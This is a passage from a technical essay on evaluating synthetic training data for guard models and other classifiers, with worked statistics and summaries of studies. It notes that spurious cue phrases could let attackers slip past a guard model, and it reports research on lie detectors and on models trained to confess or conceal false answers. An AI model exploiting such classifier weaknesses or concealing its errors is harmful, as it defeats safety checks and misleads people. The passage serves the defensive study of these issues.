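Suppose "so that I can prevent it" occurs in 120 generated lock requests, 114 of them safe, and half of the whole dataset is safe. If the phrase had no connection with the label, about 60 of the 120 would be safe. The usual test divides the gap between the observed share $\hat p$ and the base rate $p_0$ by the gap that chance would typically produce:

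$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} = \frac{0.95 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.25/120}} \approx 9.9$$

A value that large almost never occurs by chance. A guard model trained on this dataset might let through any request from a burglar who adds the phrase.

The base rate must come from the dataset. About 65% of HaloGuard's examples are safe, and against that rate the same phrase gives a $z$ of 6.9. The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent. If the 120 requests consisted of ten paraphrases of each of 12 seeds, with a correlation of 0.8 between paraphrases of the same seed, the effective sample size would be about 15 and $z$ would fall to 3.4.

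That lower value would not stand out in a large search. If a developer tests 20,000 phrases with a cut-off of 2, about 900 will exceed it by chance. A cut-off of about 4.7 keeps the risk of even one false alarm near 5%. A phrase can also have a high $z$ and be almost useless for predicting the label. For example, a phrase that occurs in 100,000 prompts, 51% of them safe, has a $z$ of 6.3. The developer should look at how many prompts contain the phrase and what share of them are safe, as well as $z$.

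The theory behind this test only partly fits safety policies. It assumes that no single word should reveal the label on its own. In 2021, Matt Gardner, the first author of the contrast-sets paper, and other researchers called a task like this a "competency problem". Under that assumption, any word with a large $z$ is an artifact. But "ransomware" probably does make a request more likely to be unsafe, so forcing every such word to a 50% share could remove useful information.

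It is better to compare the generated data with real requests that people have labelled. If 80% of real requests that mention ransomware are unsafe but 99% of the generated ones are, the problem is the 19-point difference. Counterfactual pairs in which both requests mention ransomware can remove this difference.

Counting single words can also miss cues that depend on combinations of words. Li and Zhao, for example, found a trigger word that mattered mainly when it appeared beside security vocabulary. Testing every pair is impractical because a vocabulary of 20,000 words has about 200 million possible pairs, most of which occur too rarely to test individually.

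### Hiding most of the prompt

A classifier can find combinations of features that nobody thought to count. The developer trains a small one on a part of each prompt that shouldn't determine the label, such as the first three words or the punctuation. If half the examples are safe and the classifier labels 80% correctly from the first three words alone, those words carry information about the label. The training and test data must be split by component, because otherwise the classifier may only be recognising versions of the same seed.

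In another version of the test, the developer hides the words that decide the case. For requests about locks, these could be "my own", "my neighbour's" and anything else about permission. The two requests in a perfect counterfactual pair then become identical, so no classifier can do better than chance on them. If a classifier does do better, the edits changed something besides the deciding words. Running the same test on human-labelled real requests shows how much of the remaining signal also exists in real use.

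Li and Liu applied an extreme form of this test to a finished guard model by giving it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and none is an attack by itself, so each flagged token revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, and retrained the guard model from scratch with these sentences added to the training data.

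| Harmless sentences added | Harmless trigger-word sentences accepted | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.6% | 71.1% |

Adding more sentences eventually made the guard model miss more attacks, possibly because it had begun to associate the trigger words with the label "safe". Retraining from scratch was also important. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing model, the share of harmless sentences with trigger words that it accepted rose only from 64% to 68%.

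The table probably overstates the benefit, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added sentences and the test sentences from the same instructions. The guard model may have learned to recognise their style. On a separate set of hard negatives, accuracy rose by much less, from 87.9% to 91.2%.

### Telling real text from generated text

Partial inputs can't reveal a style that runs through the whole prompt. To find one, the developer trains two classifiers to tell real examples from generated ones, one on the safe examples and one on the unsafe examples. If most of the generated examples are unsafe, a single classifier trained on both classes could succeed by detecting harm.

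The system in *Fence* had this problem. One language model, the generator, writes unsafe queries. Another, the discriminator, receives a real query and a generated one, guesses which is which and explains why. An optimiser then rewrites the generator's prompt to remove the features that identified its text as synthetic. The researchers also tried having the optimiser rewrite the discriminator's prompt. Under the original prompt, the discriminator was supposed to judge only by language, but the first rewrite described real queries as safe and synthetic ones as harmful. Every real query in the data was safe and every generated one unsafe, so the discriminator could tell them apart by harm alone. After that, the researchers optimised only the generator's prompt.

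They then tested the guards on real queries that people had labelled. The prompt injection guard had a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, of 0.92 with the full method and 0.86 with queries generated in a single pass. A second guard, meant to catch off-topic questions to a banking chatbot, scored 0.66 with the full method and 0.45 with a single pass.

The single-pass off-topic guard scored 0.45, barely above the 0.44 it would have scored by never flagging anything, since 154 of the 200 test queries were safe. Together with the reported accuracy of 73%, this score implies that it caught only about two of the 46 off-topic queries. A classifier that had learned to detect generated text would behave this way, because every test query was real. The generated queries may also have been too obviously off-topic to teach the distinction. With the full method, the guard caught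 about 22 of the 46 but wrongly flagged about 24 safe queries.

A developer with data like this can't compare real and generated text within either class, because the dataset contains no generated safe queries and no real unsafe ones. Generating safe queries with the same model would allow the comparison within the safe class and would also weaken the link between source and label.

Where both comparisons are possible, the developer can expect some success in telling the texts apart, since BERT could often identify even the human edits in Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews. It is also useful to train the detector on safe examples and then test it on unsafe ones. If it still works, the two classes share a synthetic style, and the main concern is that the training text differs from text in real use. If it fails, each class may have its own style, which a guard model could use to predict the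 label.

### Swapping the generators

The most direct test of such dependence is to swap the generators' roles. Suppose model A wrote the safe training examples and model B the unsafe ones. The developer has B write a few hundred safe requests and A a few hundred unsafe ones, then tests the guard model on them. The guard model would do about as well as before if it had learned only the policy, but would get almost everything wrong if it had learned only to recognise the two models' styles.

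Real results will usually fall between these extremes, and a drop in accuracy can have other causes. If A has had safety training, it may soften the unsafe requests until some are no longer unsafe, and the guard model's correct verdicts on those will be counted as errors. People therefore need to label the swapped examples without knowing which model wrote them or which label the developer asked for. A second set, in which a third model writes both classes, helps distinguish dependence on A and B from a general weakness on unfamiliar text.

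These tests need access to the training data or the generators, which someone who downloads a finished guard model may not have. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, presents ways to infer from a classifier's behaviour whether its developer trained it on text from language models. A positive result would be a reason to ask the developer how they made each class. It would not show that the classifier relies on synthetic style to predict the label, because the developer may have generated both classes the same way.

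## Measuring what the generated examples changed

To find out whether the generated examples moved the learned boundary closer to the policy boundary, a developer has to train the same guard model on different datasets and compare the results on human-labelled cases. Checking the labels and looking for artifacts isn't enough to establish this.

### Three training sets and two tests

Suppose the developer has 2,000 real examples and has generated 2,000 more. The comparison needs three training sets.

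| Training set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,000 real examples |
| Padded | the same 2,000, plus 2,000 generated ones |
| Collected | the same 2,000, plus 2,000 new real ones |

As in Huang and colleagues' experiment with edited examples, training with the collected set tests whether the same number of ordinary additions would have helped as much. Real borderline cases are scarce, so this set may have to be smaller. If adding 200 real cases works as well as adding 2,000 generated ones, the developer at least knows that it took about ten generated cases to match each real one.

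The models being compared also need the same amount of training. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026), a study of removing identifying details from animals' medical records, describes adding synthetic notes to 1,249 real ones until the synthetic share reached 89%. The largest training set had 11,631 notes, so the same number of passes meant about nine times as many parameter updates as with the real notes alone. To rule out longer training as the cause of a gain, the developer can stop every run after the same number of updates, or train one model on repeated copies of the real data. Each training set also needs several runs with different random seeds.

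The human-labelled boundary set tests how the guard model handles contested requests, and a random sample of traffic shows how it handles ordinary ones. Both are needed because the model could get better at judging landlords' questions but start blocking people who ask how locks work.

Two guard models tested on the same $n$ cases differ only where their verdicts disagree. If the padded model corrects $c$ of the baseline's errors and makes $w$ new ones, its gain in accuracy and the 95% margin of error are

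$$\frac{c-w}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{c+w-\frac{(c-w)^2}{n}}$$

With 24 corrections and 10 new errors among 200 boundary cases, the gain is 7 percentage points, give or take 5.6. Ordinary traffic requires a larger sample because errors are rarer there. If the padded model wrongly flags an extra 0.3% of requests and stops wrongly flagging 0.1%, the developer needs about 4,000 requests before the net increase exceeds its margin of error. But people would have to label only the 16 or so requests on which the models disagree.

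### Keeping related examples together

A paraphrase of a training example makes a poor test case because a guard model can classify it correctly by recognising the original. A component split prevents this by keeping a seed and everything generated from it in the same set. The developer links each generated example to its seeds, treats all examples connected by a chain of links as one component, and assigns each whole component to training or testing.

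Without such a split, almost every test example has another version of the same seed in the training data. If 100 seeds have 20 versions each and a random fifth of the examples go into the test set, the chance that a given test example has no relative in the training data is about $0.2^{19}$, which is effectively zero. Counterfactual pairs can have the opposite effect and make the score too low. If "my own front door" is in the training data as safe and "my neighbour's front door" is in the test set, a guard model that memorised the wording will get the test case wrong.

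Mixed examples are harder to split because each has two seeds and so joins two components. With 1,000 seeds and 2,000 random mixes, about 98% of the seeds are in a single component, which leaves almost nothing to divide. Splitting the seeds first and then generating examples separately on each side avoids this problem. The same applies when a developer shows a language model several seeds in one prompt.

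Real examples can be related to each other too. *SynBullying* (2025), a study of synthetic chats for detecting cyberbullying, uses 2,192 real messages from ten chats in which students played bullies, victims and their supporters. It trains the classifier on nine chats and tests it on the tenth, repeating this until each chat has been the test set. An earlier study of the same messages, *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025), seems to have split the data by message rather than by chat. Its training, validation and test sets each contain 30.3% harmful messages, which would be hard to achieve with ten whole chats.

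If so, their classifier could learn from other messages in the same quarrel, which would favour real training data over generated chats. The effect may be small here, since accuracy after training on real data was 81.5% in the earlier study and 80.7% with whole chats held out. However, the share of messages counted as harmful differs between the two studies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

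### When the test set is synthetic too

Even with a component split, a synthetic test set can make a guard model look better than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that freely generated prompts tend to have clean, uniform wording, which inflates apparent accuracy. In Kazemi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on synthetic validation data often exceeded 90%, but no classifier trained on synthetic messages averaged above 76% on the real test messages.

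*BARRED*, whose method has language models debate each generated label, uses both a synthetic and a human-curated test set for every task. The researchers generated the synthetic test cases separately from the training data, with different seeds, and a person verified each one. The table gives the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, with the number of cases in brackets. The gaps are in percentage points, with approximate 95% intervals.

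| Task | Human-curated | Synthetic | Gap after fine-tuning | Gap before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting employees' locations | 0.87 (112) | 0.98 (117) | +11 (4 to 18) | +15 |
| Recognising health advice | 0.89 (200) | 0.99 (123) | +10 (5 to 15) | +11 |
| Checking an agent's plan | 0.93 (164) | 0.98 (124) | +5 (0 to 10) | +1 |
| Handling repeated messages | 0.96 (158) | 0.93 (114) | −3 (−9 to 3) | +8 |

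For cases about employees' locations, the error rate is 2% on the synthetic cases and 13% on the human-curated ones, so a developer with only the synthetic cases would underestimate it. For cases about repeated messages, the error rate is higher on the synthetic cases, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the two rates may not really differ.

The last column helps explain the gaps. Even before it was fine-tuned on the generated cases, GPT-4.1-nano did much better on the synthetic tests for locations and health advice. Those synthetic cases are probably easier, perhaps because the debate had removed or rewritten the contested ones. The classifier could therefore have scored well on them without learning the generator's style.

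In plan checking, by contrast, the larger GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, scored 0.80 on the human-curated plans and 0.58 on the synthetic ones, so the synthetic plans were harder for that model. The fine-tuned classifier still did better on the synthetic plans than on the human-curated ones. Familiarity with the generator could explain this, but so could learning the task's rules properly, if the synthetic plans tested those rules more strictly.

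Synthetic tests can also make a classifier look worse. In *SynBullying*, a classifier trained on real chats had an F1 for harmful messages of 68.2 on real chats, 75.7 on chats written by the language model Grok and 37.9 on chats written by GPT-4o. An automatic tool rated 40% of Grok's messages as toxic, compared with 19% of the real ones and 2% of GPT-4o's. The classifier was the same in all three tests, so the differences in F1 came from the chats.

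Synthetic tests are still useful for finding specific faults, such as a failure on one kind of disguise. Before relying on the overall score, the developer should run an untuned model on both the synthetic and the human-labelled cases to check whether one set is easier.

### A ladder test

Accuracy on a boundary set measures how often the guard model makes errors, but not how far its learned boundary is from the policy boundary. A ladder test, which is proposed but not established, could measure that distance. People write a series of requests that runs in small steps from plainly allowed to plainly forbidden, then label each one. The guard model labels the same requests, and the developer compares where the human labels and the model's labels switch from allowed to forbidden.

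Here is an invented ladder for the lock rule, with votes from ten people and verdicts from two guard models. Each request begins "How do I open".

| Step | Rest of the request | People who say "unsafe" | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | my own front door, now that the lock has jammed? | 0 | safe | safe |
| 2 | my mother's front door? She has fallen and can't get up. | 0 | safe | safe |
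| 3 | my friend's front door without the key? He asked me to feed his cat. | 1 | safe | unsafe |
| 4 | a flat I let, to stop a leak while the tenant is away? | 2 | safe | safe |
| 5 | a flat I let, when the tenant hasn't answered for a week? | 4 | safe | safe |
| 6 | a flat I let, to look around while the tenant is out? | 8 | safe | unsafe |
| 7 | my neighbour's front door while they're on holiday? | 9 | unsafe | unsafe |
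| 8 | my neighbour's front door without anyone noticing? | 10 | unsafe | unsafe |

The majority verdict changes from safe to unsafe between steps 5 and 6. Model 1's verdict changes one step later, so it is too permissive on this ladder. Model 2's verdict changes in the right place, but it also blocks the friend with the cat, so its verdict changes three times. Model 2 may be reacting to the phrase "without the key". The developer could test this by removing the phrase from step 3 or adding it to step 1.

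The result from one ladder could be due to chance, so the developer needs many ladders. Each counts as a single observation because its steps are related. If the distance between the step where the human response changes and the step where the model's changes has a standard deviation of 1.5 steps across ladders, the average over 30 ladders has a margin of error of about half a step.

Because steps vary in size, it also helps to record the share of people who said "unsafe" at the point where the model changed its verdict. For Model 1, the share is between 80% and 90%. This share corresponds to $p^*$, the point to which one-sided label errors move the learned boundary. If it averaged 0.7 over many ladders, the label errors in the earlier example, which put $p^*$ at 0.69, would be a plausible cause. If the model changed its verdict several times on most ladders, an artifact would be more likely.

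People should write the ladders of requests, not the generator that made the training data. They should see the requests in random order, mixed with unrelated ones, because otherwise they may just choose a point in the ladder and stick to it. A change in the model's verdict should count only if it exceeds the model's ordinary variation between paraphrases.

Yin and colleagues used a similar procedure to test seven models on four levels of severity. But they reported how often the models flagged responses at each level, which doesn't show where people and a model change their verdicts on the same series.

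### Generated data in abuse detection

Much of the evidence on what generated examples add to real ones comes from studies of hate speech and bullying, although the classifiers they test aren't guard models for chatbots. For *PersonaHate*, eight language models wrote short monologues discussing 34 groups of people, in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers. Six automatic judges voted on whether each monologue was hate speech. The researchers selected 67,452 of the monologues, half of them hateful, and used them to fine-tune existing classifiers.

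The reported gain is an average over four benchmarks. Language models also wrote one of these, HateBenchSet, which covers the same 34 groups. The table therefore separates it from the three human-written benchmarks and shows changes in F1 points.

| Classifier | Model-written benchmark | Average of the human-written benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
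| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | +7.5 | +7.7 |

The first four classifiers had already trained on hate speech or toxic comments, and the generated monologues improved their average performance on human-written posts little or not at all. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model without that specific training, gained about as much on human-written posts as on model-written ones. Llama therefore seems to have learned the task from the generated data, while the others learned little beyond what human-written data had already taught them. No classifier trained on an equal number of extra real posts, so the results don't show how many generated posts would match the benefit of one real post.

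Variety mattered more than quantity. A classifier trained on 10,000 monologues from one generator about five groups had an average F1 of 72.4, while one trained on only 2,000 monologues from all eight generators about all 34 groups had an average of 72.6. Both averages again include the model-written benchmark. The paper's text gives different averages from its table, but they lead to the same conclusion.

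A small generated set also helped with new subjects. The researchers created 540 labelled examples about topics such as vaccines, masks and the war in Ukraine. Fine-tuning on them raised Llama 3.1's F1 on a benchmark of such topics from 61.0 to 76.7. A developer who has just added a clause about tenants is in a similar position, except that hate speech about a new topic isn't necessarily borderline.

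*SynBullying* tests generated chats both as a replacement for real ones and as an addition. All the scores below are for real chats.

| Training data | F1 on harmful messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 68.2 | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o's chats | 49.0 | 53.7% |
| Grok's chats | 50.5 | 57.7% |
| Llama's chats | 53.4 | 71.9% |
| Real and GPT-4o's | 65.8 | 78.1% |
| Real and Grok's | 67.7 | 80.6% |
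| Real and Llama's | 68.7 | 81.2% |

About 36% of the real messages are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 53. Training on generated chats alone gave no better F1 than that, although Llama's chats gave better accuracy. Adding generated chats to real ones changed F1 by between −2.4 and +0.5 points. With only ten real chats, differences that small are hard to distinguish from chance.

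The first version of *Synthetic vs. Gold* reported a more favourable result on the same messages. According to its abstract, adding synthetic data to real data gave better results than using real data alone for all three generators. The final version omits this experiment and lists combining the two kinds of data as future work, so the earlier result is only weak evidence that doing so helps.

### How much was the text worth, and how much the labels?

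The final version compares real and synthetic datasets of equal size. Kazemi and colleagues trained BERT at least 45 times on each dataset and tested it on 439 real messages.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,314 real messages, labelled by people | 81.5% |
| Real messages, labelled by Llama | 79.1% |
| The same number of messages written by Llama | 73.4% |
| Twice as many messages written by Llama | 75.8% |
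| The same number written by GPT-4o | 70.2% |
| The same number written by Grok | 52.2% |

A classifier that never flagged anything would score 69.7%, because 69.7% of the test messages are harmless. Training on the real data raised the score to 81.5%, and training on Llama's double-sized set raised it to 75.8%, which Kazemi and colleagues describe as close. Llama's set therefore produced about half the improvement over that baseline that the real data did, and GPT-4o's messages produced almost none.

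Performance fell by 2.4 points when Llama labeled real messages and by 8.1 points when it also wrote the messages, so most of the loss came from the generated text. If a developer has real requests near the boundary but can't afford to have people label them all, letting a model label the rest may be better than generating new requests. Privacy rules must allow this, and people still have to check the labels on requests closest to the boundary.

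In this study, matching the accuracy from real messages took roughly four to ten times as many generated ones. Training on a fifth of the real data, about 263 messages, gave an accuracy of 73.7%, and training on half of it, 657 messages, gave 79.4%. Training on twice the original amount of Llama's data, about 2,600 messages, gave an accuracy between those two. Training on two copies of the real data gave 81.7%, almost the same as one copy, so longer training made little difference here.

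Other studies have compared human and model labels on real text. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human-labelled tweets had an average F1 2.9 to 3.3 points higher than those trained on the same number labelled by a language model. Training on 11,451 model-labelled tweets reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The model's labels cost less than 70 cents in total, so a developer might well accept that gap for an easy task.

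Cleaning up model labels also helps only partly. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that removing low-confidence labels or combining several labels for each text recovered 60–75% of the performance lost by not using human labels. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), which covers 32 datasets in eight languages, found that training on real labelled data generally worked best, with sentiment as the main exception.

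*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, cites two studies with more favorable results. In a 2025 study by Horych, classifiers trained on the combined labels of several language models matched those trained on human labels. In a 2022 study by Hartvigsen, machine-generated text substantially improved the detection of implicit toxicity, which human annotators often find hard to identify. The survey also warns that generated data can carry over or amplify a model's biases. All these results are averages over mostly ordinary text, so a small average gap could hide a large one near the boundary.

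### Choosing the proportion

No fixed ratio of synthetic to real data works everywhere. *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (Koedinger, 2025) reports the best results with 80% synthetic and 20% human-coded data, for a classifier that assesses students' written answers. In *SynBullying*, even the best addition of synthetic data barely helped.

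The acceptable proportion of generated examples depends partly on label errors. The table uses the earlier generator, which labels 30% of unsafe requests safe and 5% of safe requests unsafe, and assumes that the real labels are correct. It shows where the learned boundary ends up if the contested region has the same mix of real and generated examples as the rest of the data.

| Generated share | Generated examples per 1,000 real ones | Learned boundary ($p^*$) |
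|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 333 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 4,000 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 0.66 |

Much of the shift has already occurred when generated examples make up half the data. The contested region may contain almost no real examples, so the generated share there could be near 100% and the boundary near 0.69, even if only a quarter of the whole dataset is generated. The developer should therefore calculate the share separately for borderline examples.

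Giving generated examples less weight in the training loss has a similar effect to using fewer of them. If each of 9,000 generated examples counts one-ninth as much as a real one, together they have the same total weight as 1,000 real examples but keep their variety. The developer can try several weights or proportions, using the same number of training updates each time, and choose the one that works best on human-labelled validation cases. The final test needs separate cases because the developer has already used the validation cases to make that choice.

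### Realistic examples that didn't transfer

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with Anthropic, tested a version of the idea that examples teach a more general boundary if they come from the behaviour a classifier will meet in use. Earlier lie detectors had transferred badly to new kinds of lie, possibly because researchers had trained them on lies that the models would not have told on their own.

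Hopkins and colleagues therefore had models produce their own examples. They asked a model a question neutrally to learn what it believed, then asked again under pressure, for example by casting the model as a company's spokesperson. If the answers conflicted, they treated the second as a candidate lie, which GPT-5 reviewed. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

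They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half the types of lie and testing on the other half. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning it. Adding more kinds of training data didn't close the gap between trained and new types.

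The pattern of successes suggests that the detectors learned the form of each situation. Training on cases where a model falsely denied that it could read ASCII art helped them detect deliberately bad chess, since both involve a false claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

Realistic origin was therefore not enough for transfer. Origin may still matter, because the study doesn't compare equal numbers of natural and constructed lies. The researchers also designed the situations. About a quarter of the labels changed during GPT-5's review, so some of the failure may come from doubtful labels.

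The equivalent test for a guard model keeps a whole kind of request out of training. For example, a developer could train on requests about houses and test on requests about cars and safes. If the data were split only by component, all three subjects could appear in both the training and test sets, so a high score could reflect familiarity with each subject. The developer should also test a larger model given only the written policy. In the lie study, the much larger Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with a simple prompt.

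Another 2026 experiment did compare constructed and natural examples directly, though it trained a language model to admit errors rather than training a classifier. Chaurasia, Tan and Li fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short dialogues containing a factual answer and a question about whether it was a lie. The model learned to confess when the answer was wrong. Two versions of the training data used the same questions and number of examples, but the wrong answers were the model's own mistakes in one version and answers it had never given in the other.

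Honesty transferred much better when the model was trained on constructed errors than when it was trained on its own mistakes. In one test, Chaurasia and colleagues gave the model right and wrong answers to defend and told it to conceal any mistake. After training on constructed errors, its confession rate was 48 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. After training on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points. The researchers tested two explanations, one of which was that the model believed its own mistakes, but neither accounted for the result. They used only one model and mostly one random seed.

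Training on the constructed errors also made the model's ordinary answers much less accurate. On questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, this model gave wrong answers 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes and 9% for the original when asked again. A developer who tested only for honesty would have picked the constructed examples and missed the loss of accuracy.
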